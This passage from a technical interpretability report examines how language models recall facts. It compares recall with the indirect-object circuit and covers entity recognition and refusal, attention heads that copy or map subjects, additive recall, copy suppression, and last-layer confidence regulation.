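Recognition can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse. Anthropic's researchers think that recognising the name led the model to attempt an answer. If so, the detector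 responded to a familiar person but did not exclude a false title.

Studies of other models also distinguish recognizing a name from knowing facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a 2026 study of a Polish family of models, measured how well internal activity separates famous athletes from obscure ones. It reports scores between 0.971 and 1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Yet by the study's strictest standard, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) gave correct answers about none of 42 well-known entities, and the largest (11 billion) about 19. The signal also partly reflected how names look, since it separated obscure real names from invented ones with scores of 0.70 to 0.82.

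Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used Polish names to test twelve models from four families. Probes of the models' activity separated real entities from invented ones in every family, but only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer. The largest models of the other three families gave no refusals in 1,600 answers each, so the familiarity information in their activity did not lead them to refuse.

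In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka steered along the difference between the average vectors for familiar and unfamiliar athletes:

| Athletes | Direction of steering | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | towards unfamiliar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or invented | towards familiar | 73% | 0% |

When steered towards familiarity, the model fluently invented biographies. This broadly replicates Ferrando and colleagues' result in a newer model, with a much larger effect when steering towards familiarity. But the test covered only 42 athletes in each of three groups, and the steering continued throughout each answer. Brzezinka therefore does not claim that the familiarity signal the model normally forms while reading the prompt controls its refusals. Other factors also affect refusals, since Gemma refused 52 to 64 percent of the time on real people but only 3 percent on cities.

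*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) challenges the idea that recall begins with a detection step. It tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, some about events after the model's training data ended. All 147 refusals were to questions about these later events, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, though it answered 156 of them wrongly. The date, rather than the lack of a fact, seems to have triggered refusal in this model.

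Kazei also steered the model away from refusal. Most refusals became false answers, but answers that had been right stayed right. Steering towards refusal changed how most wrong answers began, but only about a third of the new answers were refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its internal vectors, produced the same proportion of refusals. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer opens, not the knowledge behind it. The model graded its own answers, but a second grader with web access largely agreed.

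A model can also refuse a question it is able to answer. In an example from another Transformer Circuits Thread article, a model that normally answers a question about the square root of 27 correctly avoided it when told to act as a preschool student. The role made its "I don't know" features more active.

### Duplicate detection and entity recognition

| | Duplicate detection in IOI | Recognition of a known entity |
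|---|---|---|
| What the model detects | a name that occurred earlier in the prompt | a name that is familiar from training |
| What the signal identifies | the repeated name and its place | whether the subject is familiar |
| What the signal works against | attention to "John" | the refusal to answer |
| Effect on the choice of answer | favours "Mary" over "John" | does not favour one sport or city over another |

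Recognition meets part of the detection condition. Models form a signal about the subject before the last heads extract an answer, and changing that signal changes the output. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, changing it also changes how much those heads attend to the subject. But the condition requires a signal about which candidate is wrong, and recognition does not provide one. The same known-entity feature is active for a basketball player, a city and a song, so its activity alone cannot indicate that "Sydney" is the wrong answer for the capital of Australia.

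In a chat model, the known-answer features do suppress one wrong candidate for the next token, the "I" of "I apologize", which makes "Basketball" more likely. But this candidate is much the same for every question, and suppressing it doesn't help the model choose between basketball and baseball. Models can also recall facts when there is no refusal to suppress. A model learns most of its facts before the chat training that teaches it to refuse, and the earlier studies of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia traced recall in models without chat training.

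These experiments do not rule out a different detection step. They mostly compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones, which is a good way to find a signal of familiarity. A signal against "Sydney" might appear only when comparing two prompts about Australia, as in the test that asks for its capital and its largest city.

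## What attention copies to the last position

The mover heads in the IOI circuit copy the name they read, "Mary", to the last position. Late heads in factual recall also read an earlier position, usually the subject, but they may not copy the token they read. For "The capital of France is", a head could bring "France" to the last position, where an MLP would turn it into "Paris". It could also write "Paris" directly. Or it could slightly raise the scores of many tokens, so that "Paris" scores highest only when the contributions of several heads are added together. Researchers have found evidence for each account, and some heads fit more than one.

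### Copying the country and converting it later

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave models a solved example followed by a new question. They used the logit lens at the last position to see which tokens each layer favoured. For questions about capitals, the top token was first the country's name, then the capital in later layers. They compare this to computing a function such as get_capital(x), and call the two stages argument formation and function application.

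In GPT-2 medium, they traced the switch to the MLP in layer 19. Its output works like a fixed offset o, which turns a country into its capital whichever country the question is about:

$$x_{\text{Warsaw}} \approx x_{\text{Poland}} + o \qquad x_{\text{Beijing}} \approx x_{\text{China}} + o$$

Word vectors from much older and simpler language models follow the same arithmetic. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* suggests that the MLP's offset may be the vector for "Athens" minus the vector for "Greece", computed using only the information that certain attention heads carry about a word's meaning.

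Merullo and colleagues report this pattern for relations that pair each subject with one answer, but it disappeared when the answer was in the prompt. A model therefore seems to skip the conversion when it can copy the answer directly, as in IOI.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) looked for the components behind these stages in GPT-2 small, the model used in the IOI study. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", to make 225 prompts, none of which included a solved example. Under the logit lens, the country became prominent at layer 9, where its probability could reach 50 percent. The capital first overtook it at layer 10.

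To find the heads responsible, they used path patching to replace each head's contribution to the final residual stream with its average over all the prompts, which removes information about the country. Heads 9.8 and 10.0 supported the right capital most. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly they write in the direction of the country's name. The correlation is 0.77 for head 9.8 and 0.90 for head 10.0, similar to the more than 0.81 for the mover heads in IOI.

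These heads do copy, but they copy "France". The prompt contains no rival capital, but "France" itself briefly becomes the model's leading candidate, and a later component has to move "Paris" ahead of it.

### How an MLP could put the capital ahead

That component seems to be the MLP in layer 10, since the capital ranks below the country just before it and above the country just after. But applying the logit lens to this MLP's output gives both words a probability of about zero. The output is nearly perpendicular to both words' unembedding vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.048 for the country and 0.034 for the capital.

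A vector like this can still change which word leads. If m is the MLP's output and u is a token's unembedding vector, then, leaving out normalisation, the MLP changes the gap between the two logits by

$$m \cdot (u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{France}})$$

This can be positive even when m is a poor match for "Paris" itself, and a long vector can have an effect even if it points only slightly in the right direction. Lv and colleagues therefore warn against judging MLPs by the logit lens alone.

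To find what the MLP adds, they approximated its output as a weighted sum of the inputs it receives in that layer plus a constant:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r$$

Here a is the output of each attention head in the layer, r is the residual stream before the layer, and the weights w and the vector b are the same for every prompt. The MLP amplifies the contributions of heads with positive weights and partly cancels those of heads with negative weights. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these approximations hardly changed the correct capital's average logit (13.08 compared with 13.15).

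In layer 9, ten of the twelve heads have negative weights, and head 9.8 has the highest weight, 0.08. Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP makes the copied country stand out, but this weight means that the MLP strengthens the head's contribution by only about 8 percent.

For layer 10, they projected b onto the plane containing the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital, which discards everything that affects neither logit. The cosine similarity between the projected b and the direction from country to capital was 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the whole output of the MLP. They interpret b as the function that turns "France" into "Paris".

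The 0.946 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two directions in a plane often agree by chance. For a single country, a random vector projected this way would reach 0.946 about 10 percent of the time and 0.361 about 38 percent of the time. A high average over many countries is less likely to be luck, but the countries share one b, so they are not independent tests. Lv and colleagues also didn't test whether removing b from layer 10 makes the capital lose its lead.

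Similar results in other models are better evidence. The equivalent figure is 0.661 in GPT-2 medium, 0.821 in GPT-2 large and 0.88 in one layer of Llama 2 7B. In GPT-2 small, it is 0.635 for a second task, naming the company that developed a product. However, choosing the layer involved some judgement. In GPT-2 large, the capital first overtakes the country at layer 22, but Lv and colleagues place the conversion at layer 27, where the country's probability falls sharply and the match with b is best.

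OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, does not fit. Given a prompt about the capital of England, the b of its layer-20 MLP points from "England" towards "not" (similarity 0.778) and hardly at all towards "London" (0.1). Lv and colleagues write that "London" gained as a by-product of the fall in "England". But their table shows "London" falling from 4.17 to 3.21 percent and "England" rising from 67.4 to 74.4 percent, so it's unclear what this MLP did.

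Even where the account works, b is the same vector for France and for Japan, so it represents something like "from a country to its capital" and cannot store the individual facts. The link between France and Paris must come from elsewhere. It could come from the arrangement of the token vectors, if "Paris" is already close to "France" plus the offset, or from the attention heads.

### Heads that serve both tasks

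Lv and colleagues studied the same model as Wang and colleagues, so their lists of heads are directly comparable. Head 10.0, one of the three mover heads in IOI, also plays a part in recalling capitals. Two other heads from the IOI circuit do too, but only in some prompts.

| Head | In IOI | With capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | mover head | copies the country |
| 9.8 | not in the circuit | copies the country and writes some capitals |
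| 11.2 | backup mover head | acts as a mover when the prompt says "France's capital" |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | attends to the capital in a solved example |

Both circuits also contain the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10.

Head 10.0 does much the same thing in both tasks: it attends to a word and writes that word at the last position. It is active on product questions too, unlike head 9.8. Lv and colleagues think that head 10.0 also amplifies whatever answer the residual stream already favours. The copied word is the answer in IOI but the wrong word on capital questions, where the model needs another step. The shared head is therefore evidence for a general copying component, but it does little to explain how the model gets from "France" to "Paris".

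Head 8.6 is a more intriguing overlap because a solved example such as "The capital of Italy is Rome" puts another capital in the prompt. A mover head could copy "Rome" by mistake, and suppressing attention to it could prevent that. Lv and colleagues found that head 8.6 supports the right capital more strongly when the prompt includes examples, and they suggest it signals that the answer should be a capital's name. They did not test whether it makes other heads attend less to "Rome".

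### Heads that write the answer themselves

Head 9.8 can map a country to its capital as well as copy. When Lv and colleagues multiplied the vector at the country's position by the head's W_OV and converted the result into token scores, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. The head still produced some capitals when it read the country's initial embedding, before any MLP had added to it.

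The head's own parameters therefore hold part of the link between France and Paris. Geva and colleagues also found such links in the parameters of some heads in larger models. Head 10.0 showed no such ability. But head 9.8's contribution is not enough to put the capital ahead of the country by the end of layer 9.

The strongest challenge to the idea that heads pass on the country comes from Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They searched automatically for circuits in GPT-2 medium by removing one connection at a time and keeping those that mattered to the answer. The circuits contained less than 10 percent of the model's connections. These circuits put the right answer among the ten most likely tokens 73 percent of the time on facts the model already knew, compared with 98 percent for the full model.

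For "The official language of France is", Yao and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Head 14.13 attends to the relation and writes words such as "language".
2. Head 14.7 attends to "France", and its output already contains "French".
3. The MLP in layer 17 receives both outputs, and "French" becomes the leading token.
4. Later heads, including 18.14 and 20.6, raise its probability further.

The probability of "France" at the last position stayed close to zero in every layer. It should have risen there if head 14.7 passed on the country for the MLP to convert, so Yao and colleagues conclude that the head extracts the answer from the subject's position. The MLP still matters, but it seems to combine what the heads have written.

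This does not refute the results of Lv and colleagues, because the two groups used different relations and a word can be present in the vector even when its probability is low. The example also follows only one fact, and Yao and colleagues could not check how well their circuit for capitals generalises, because both the circuit and the full model scored zero on the held-out test facts.

Yao and colleagues' experiments with ROME, which edits a fact by changing one MLP, show how a single head can fit both accounts. For a product made by Intel, head 15.3 originally attended to "Controller", part of the product's name, and wrote "Controller". After they edited the MLP so that the model would answer "Intel", the same head wrote "Intel", even though the edit had not changed the head's parameters. The head writes the answer if an earlier MLP has added it to the vector at the subject, and otherwise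 writes the subject's name.

### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue that recall usually depends on many weak contributions, whereas both accounts so far assume that a few components supply the answer. They gave Pythia 2.8B about a hundred prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it usually ranked first.

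Their main tool divides a head's direct effect on a token's logit according to where the head read. Since a head writes a weighted sum over positions, its effect on a token t is also a sum, up to normalisation:

$$\text{effect on } t = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\left(x_j W_{OV}\right) \cdot u_t$$

They add up the terms for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens separately. They call a head a subject head if the subject contributes more than ten times as much to the right answer's score as the relation does, a relation head if the ratio is reversed, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

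Subject heads write facts about the subject, each from its own narrow range. Head 16.20, the most important head in Google DeepMind's study of athletes, writes "Basketball" for Michael Jordan and "Soccer" for David Beckham. For the same names, head 17.2 writes "USA" and "England". Each head's weights select one kind of information from a vector that contains several. These heads often write their kind of fact even when the prompt calls for a different kind. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit for "basketball".

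Relation heads instead raise words that fit the relation, largely regardless of the subject. For "England has the capital city of", the top relation head raises "city", "metropolitan", "London", "Paris" and "Delhi", and it would raise much the same words for any other country. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance did not fall on average. The MLPs at the last position also raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. For the England prompt, "Budapest" and "Oslo" are among the words they raise most.

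Two mixed heads show how the sum can be right when one of its parts is wrong. For the Colosseum prompt, Chughtai and colleagues report each head's effect on "Italy" and "Rome". They do not add the two heads together, but the sum is simple:

| | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Head 23.22, reading the Colosseum | 0.960 | 0.722 |
| Head 23.22, reading "is in the country of" | 0.304 | 0.220 |
| Head 23.22 in total | 1.257 | 0.938 |
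| Head 26.8, reading the Colosseum | 0.963 | 1.110 |
| Head 26.8, reading "is in the country of" | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| Head 26.8 in total | 1.072 | 1.206 |
| Both heads | 2.329 | 2.144 |

The totals differ slightly from the sums of the parts, mostly because of normalisation and other positions. Head 26.8 alone would favour "Rome", which is related to the Colosseum but is not a country. With head 23.22 included, "Italy" leads by 0.185, and neither head lowers the score of "Rome". The full model adds many other contributions.

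### Why agreement could replace suppression

"Italy" wins because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country. "Rome" has only the first advantage and "Spain" only the second. If the components that read the subject add s to each fact about it, and those that read the relation add r to each country, the logits are

$$\text{Italy} = s + r \qquad \text{Rome} = s \qquad \text{Spain} = r$$

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a system that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The system then subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of 6 end up above zero. Neither part can solve the task alone, and nothing in the system targets a particular wrong answer.

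They also give a reason why raising wrong answers might do little harm. After softmax, a moderate lead in logits is enough to make each rival unlikely. In an invented case where s and r are both 4 and 50 wrong candidates each receive only one of them, the right answer is about 55 times as probable as any rival, though the rivals together still hold nearly half of the total probability. If s and r are both 8, the right answer has a probability of about 98 percent, so stronger agreement can have much the same effect as removing the rivals.

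This shows that active suppression is not always necessary, though models may still use it. Chughtai and colleagues argue only that small amounts of wrong output do the model little harm. When they calculated how much each type of component contributed to the right answer's logit, they left out several components that lowered it. Among the rest, subject heads supplied 18 percent, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent.

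To test whether the parts matter, they blocked each type's direct path to the output and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. A higher loss means the right answer is less probable.

| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
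| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |

Relation heads and MLPs matter a great deal, but their main effect is to separate sports or cities from all the other words in the vocabulary, not to pick out the right one. The logit difference between "London" and "Paris" would miss most of this effect. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the IOI study has the same limitation.

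Subject and relation are less cleanly separated than the labels imply. In Pythia 6.9B, head 26.6 reads only the relation but writes "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Information about the athlete had evidently moved to the words "plays the sport of" before the head read them. Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but they tested only a few hand-picked facts, mostly involving common words such as sports and countries.

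### What directs the heads to the subject

None of these studies of recall has found a group of heads comparable to the S-inhibition heads, which direct the movers' attention in IOI. Lv and colleagues looked for what makes the mover heads attend to the country, but the heads that influence the movers were scattered through the model, and each had a very small effect. They suspect that several routes work together and can compensate for one another, which would hide each route's importance.

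Yao and colleagues found that head 14.7, which writes "French", receives most of its input from head 7.14, whose output includes names of languages, such as "Arabic". They suggest that head 7.14 switches on head 14.7 when the prompt is about a language, but they did not confirm this.

Chughtai and colleagues observed something similar in head 17.2, which attends more to the subject when the requested attribute is a country or a city. Because the relation comes after the subject in these prompts, it must affect this attention through the query, as the S-inhibition heads do. Attention could therefore select between two answers stored at the same position if a different head extracts each. But Chughtai and colleagues found only a few such cases, all involving countries, and consider the mechanism relatively unimportant. Head 22.17, by contrast, attends strongly to a basketball player's name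 whichever attribute is requested.

An error in GPT-2 medium shows what can happen without effective selection. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both the right answer, "Ringgit", and the wrong one, "Malaysian", build up in the earlier layers. Yao and colleagues found that head 15.10 then writes "Malaysian" at the last position. "Ringgit" rises again in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to become the model's top prediction.

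### How far "copying" describes recall

| Component | What it reads | What it writes | Is this copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mover heads in IOI | "Mary" | "Mary" | yes |
| Head 10.0 with capitals | "France" | "France" | yes, but the word is not the answer |
| Head 9.8 with capitals | "France" | "France" and some capitals | partly, since its weights supply some capitals |
| Head 15.3 after an edit | a subject to which an MLP has added "Intel" | "Intel" | yes, from information the model added |
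| Subject heads | a subject with many stored facts | one kind of fact | yes, but selectively |
| Relation heads | "capital city of" | many cities | no |

The closest match to IOI is a head that copies an answer an earlier MLP has already written at the subject. Yao and colleagues' edited model is a clear example, but ROME creates an unusually strong association, so a fact learned in ordinary training may behave differently. A head that copies "France" is still copying, but a later MLP completes the recall. If the head's own weights produce "Paris", that part of its output is not copied.

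In the additive account, several heads write different sets of candidates, including some wrong ones, and the right answer is the candidate that the sets share. This account differs most from the IOI algorithm because no single head has to copy the one candidate left after suppression.

All of these studies used models released by early 2024, and the most detailed results come from GPT-2 and Pythia, so the balance may be different in newer models. Nief and colleagues found recall at the last position in Gemma and Llama 3. This would fit either conversion by an MLP or a mapping in the heads' own weights, but they did not test whether attention first brings the subject's name to that position.

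## Suppression when a single fact is recalled

After "The capital of France is", the model's candidates for the next word include "Paris", "France" copied from the prompt, other capitals, and common words such as "not". Researchers have found components that lower the score for "France" and others that lower it for "Paris" itself, but none that specifically lowers it for another capital such as "Rome".

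### Copy suppression in head 10.7

In the IOI sentence, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the score of "Mary", the right answer. To find out what this head does outside that task, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on ordinary web text. They describe its main role in three steps, illustrated here with "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
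2. At the last position, head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

Here the order is copy, detect, suppress, whereas in the IOI circuit detection and attention suppression both come before the movers copy a name. The trigger also differs, because head 10.7 responds to a prediction the model is already forming, not to a repetition in the prompt. This explains the head's odd behaviour in IOI, where it attends to "Mary" after the movers have written that name and lowers the model's prediction of it, though not by enough to change the answer.

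On web text, the same behaviour often helps. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head makes a third "Adobe" less likely and so makes "passwords" more likely. McDougall and colleagues took the 5 percent of predictions that the head affected most and sampled cases where removing the head made the model worse. About 80 percent of these cases fitted the three steps.

They also tested the head's weights. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, when the head reads a vector that represents a single token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. To test where the head reads, they gave it a query that represented a prediction of one token and compared that query with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the key for the same token for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when both query and key came from input vectors, which suggests that the head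 doesn't simply match similar vectors, even though GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers deleted everything else the head does. They kept only its negative effect on the tokens it reads, and only for the 5 percent of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They compared the result with replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average:

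$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head removed}}}$$

D is the KL divergence, which measures how much the altered predictions differ from the normal ones. The share was 76.9 percent over all the text and 88.1 percent in the 1 percent of cases where the head mattered most. These figures cover only the head's direct path to the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's performance. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

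There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 medium, the test of where heads read identified two of the three heads that most oppose the right answer in IOI. Pythia models show a weaker form of copy suppression, and it is unclear whether the heads that lower "John" in Pythia also respond to an earlier prediction. In Dahiya and Blondin's tests, the strongest of these heads put 34 percent of its attention on the second "John" in the 410M model and 53 percent in the 1B model, but Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads for their effect on the answer.

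Copy suppression does not always follow copying, either. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a study of small models that sort lists of numbers, describes a suppressing head that works in parallel with the copying head. The paper points out that this head can't read the copying head's output, so it is hard to describe the suppression as correcting an earlier mistake.

### Lowering the copied country

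On prompts about the capital of France, head 9.8 copies "France" to the last position in layer 9. If copy suppression applies here, head 10.7 should then attend back to "France" and lower its logit. It cannot lower the logits of "Paris" or "Rome" this way, because neither word is in the prompt.

Lv and colleagues tested head 10.7 together with 11.10, the other negative head from IOI. They replaced both heads' outputs with averages over prompts about different countries. The country's probability then fell less in layer 10 but still fell sharply in layer 11. The capital's probability rose slightly but stayed low. Lv and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly suppress the country.

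Their path patching results complicate this conclusion because both heads also lower the correct capital's logit. The two results are compatible, since removing the heads could raise the logits of both "France" and "Paris", and "France" would then take much of the probability that "Paris" would otherwise gain. The heads might lower "Paris" because the vector at "France" already contains information about it. The weight tests on head 10.7 can't show whether this is the reason, because they used vectors that each represented a single word.

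Lowering the score for "France" is the closest parallel to the removal of "John" in IOI, because "France" is a wrong candidate that appears in the prompt and that a head has copied to the last position. But the negative heads lower its score after the copying, so this is output suppression. Lowering it also doesn't help the model choose between capitals such as "Paris" and "Rome".

### Lowering the right answer in the last layer

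The correct capital also loses probability in the final layers of GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues tracked the answer's rank and described the answer as keeping its lead through these layers. Lv and colleagues tracked its probability instead and found that it fell steeply. Including solved examples in the prompt made the fall smaller but did not eliminate it.

They attributed the suppression to both the attention heads and the MLP in the last layer. Most of the heads are largely idle and attend to the first token of the prompt, but some of these still write frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and a comma, which could dilute the answer. The MLP then seems to push the prediction further towards common words. To reverse these effects, they first forced the heads to attend only to the last position. They then subtracted b, the constant part of the MLP's output that they had estimated by regression,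 as they did for the MLP in layer 10.

| GPT-2 small, no solved examples | Probability of the capital after the last attention layer | Probability of the capital in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 13.41% | 5.53% |
| Attention restricted to the last position | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| Attention restricted and b subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

The last layer therefore has a large effect on the right answer, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the causes of that effect. A head forced to attend to the last position stops copying from the first token, but it also produces new output from a vector that already favours the capital. Part of the rise from 13.41 to 31.68 percent could come from this new output. Blocking the heads one at a time had not removed the suppression. Heads in the same layer don't receive one another's outputs, so the others could not have compensated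 for the blocked head. This supports the view of Lv and colleagues that many heads contribute.

The evidence for the account of the MLP is weaker. If the MLP steers the prediction from the capital towards an average of common words, b should point in that direction. Within the plane containing the two vectors, the cosine similarity is 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large. The similarity is relatively small in GPT-2 small, the source of the 25.93 percent result, although the full vector b resembles the average word vector (0.933). The researchers call this hypothesis anecdotal because they could test it only in the GPT-2 family, where they had data on word frequencies.

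Subtracting the MLP's constant also helped the right answer in OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, so last-layer suppression is not unique to GPT-2. But the role of attention varies between models. In Llama 2 7B, the last layer's attention heads raise the right answer and only the MLP lowers it. Only one of the 32 heads in that layer is largely idle.

Whatever its purpose, b cannot choose the correct capital, because it is the same vector for every country.

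### Suppression as protection against overconfidence

Lv and colleagues suggest that the last layer protects the model from overconfidence. The training loss is large when the model gives the actual next token a very low probability, but it falls only slightly when the probability of a correct prediction rises from 98 to 99 percent. A component that slightly weakens every strong prediction could therefore lower the average loss, even though it makes right answers less probable.

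A test of this idea has to include wrong predictions, but the capital experiments measured only the right answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide the missing comparison on ordinary text in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They studied neurons in the last MLP, including entropy neurons, which increase entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

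They do so through normalisation, which earlier formulas in this report left out. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size:

$$\text{logits} = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}\,W_U$$

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the numbers in x. An entropy neuron adds a large vector in a direction that W_U maps almost to zero. This barely changes the numerator's effect on the logits, but it increases σ, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. If the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than another token's and the neuron makes σ a third larger, the gap falls to 3. "Paris" is still the more probable token, but it goes from about 55 times as probable as the other to about 20 times.

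In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues limited one of these neurons, 11.2378, to its average activity. They found that the neuron normally makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. They also found entropy neurons in models from five families, with up to 7 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that last-layer MLPs contain components that reduce confidence, and that the reduction can be useful.

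This is weaker evidence about recalling capitals. The most detailed case study gave GPT-2 small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, and the model became very confident during the copy. Limiting the activity of neuron 11.2378 during the copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent. When the researchers disabled three induction heads, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level before the repetition. Two of those heads, 5.5 and 6.9, also belong to the indirect object circuit. A plain question about a capital repeats nothing, so it would lack this particular trigger.

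Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that change the balance between common and rare tokens, but at least one works in the opposite direction to the proposed push towards common words. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M reduces confidence by lowering the probability of common tokens and raising that of rare ones, apparently because the model otherwise overpredicts common words. This doesn't contradict a result from another model, but it shows that a model can become less confident without moving towards "the" and "and".

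Head 10.7 may serve a similar purpose. McDougall and colleagues found that it increases entropy and reduces overconfidence, while most heads do the opposite. They treat this as one possible reason the head develops. Another is that head 10.7 learns to correct early heads, which copy too readily because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. In that case, the effect on confidence could be incidental.

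Suppression in the last layer plausibly protects the model against overconfidence, but this is unproven. The suppression of "Paris" may partly reflect uncertainty about wording, because "The capital of France is" can reasonably continue with "a" or "not". Lv and colleagues observed such safe continuations. Testing their explanation would require prompts on which the model confidently recalls the wrong capital. If it is right, removing the suppression should make the model's losses on those prompts much larger.

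### Late layers that respond to other layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar suppression in a larger model, where late MLPs often directly lowered the logit of the model's top token. They measured each layer's direct effect on that logit in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts that the model could complete correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

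These MLPs seem to respond to what earlier layers write. When the researchers replaced an attention layer's output with values from other prompts, the later MLPs lowered the top token less, and a later attention layer often raised it more. In one example, removing attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of attention in layer 20. The researchers named this compensation by later attention the Hydra effect.

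An invented example shows how these responses can hide a component's importance. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of "baseball", and a late MLP responds by subtracting 1.5. After the experimenter removes the attention layer, the MLP subtracts only 0.4, a gain of 1.1, and another attention layer adds 1.0 more than usual:

$$\text{change after ablation} = -3.0 + 1.1 + 1.0 = -0.9$$

The ablation makes the layer look less than a third as important as its direct contribution of 3 suggests. In the Chinchilla model, compensation at the middle layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, as it does here. The source of the compensation changed with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLPs that lowered the token's logit less than before.

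Models can develop this backup behaviour without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2 small learned it from dropout, but Chinchilla also shows it, and Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout. McGrath and colleagues do not know why a model would develop the behaviour when it never loses a layer in ordinary use.

Copy suppression explains part of the compensation in GPT-2 small. Removing the IOI movers leaves less of "Mary" at the last position, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the compensation in later components to this drop in suppression. The backup heads, which normally attend less to a name that the movers have copied, attend to it more when the movers are removed and copy it themselves.

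Ablating a suppressing head can be just as misleading. If head 10.7 is removed, the prediction of "love" is still there when head 11.10 runs, and head 11.10 can suppress it instead. Removing only head 10.7 may therefore have little effect, even if the model strongly suppresses "love". Likewise, if removing each head in turn has little effect on "Rome", the model may still be suppressing it.

Newer models may make such results even harder to interpret. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, whereas the outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly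 reinforcing. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

This happens without any ablation. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution, and the next layer adjusted its correction. Removing a layer from Llama 3 therefore removes both its output and part of what causes the next layer's output. The researchers interpret the pattern as layers adding candidate features and later layers removing the inappropriate ones. But they measured whole layers on general text, so their result does not show that one layer adds "Rome" and the next removes it. The pattern is also strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, before the final-layer suppression that Lv and colleagues describe.

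### Whether any of this suppresses a rival answer

None of these results shows attention heads suppressing a rival capital. The negative heads lower the score of a word that other heads have already copied. The late MLPs in the Chinchilla model lower whichever token leads. In those experiments the leading token was the right answer, so the MLPs reduced its lead. If a wrong answer were leading, the same MLPs might reduce its lead over the right one, but McGrath and colleagues studied only facts that the model knew.

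The backup heads attend less to one word because the mover heads have already copied it. In IOI that word is the right answer, "Mary". The drop in attention keeps the model from copying "Mary" twice, but doesn't stop it from copying "John", the wrong answer.

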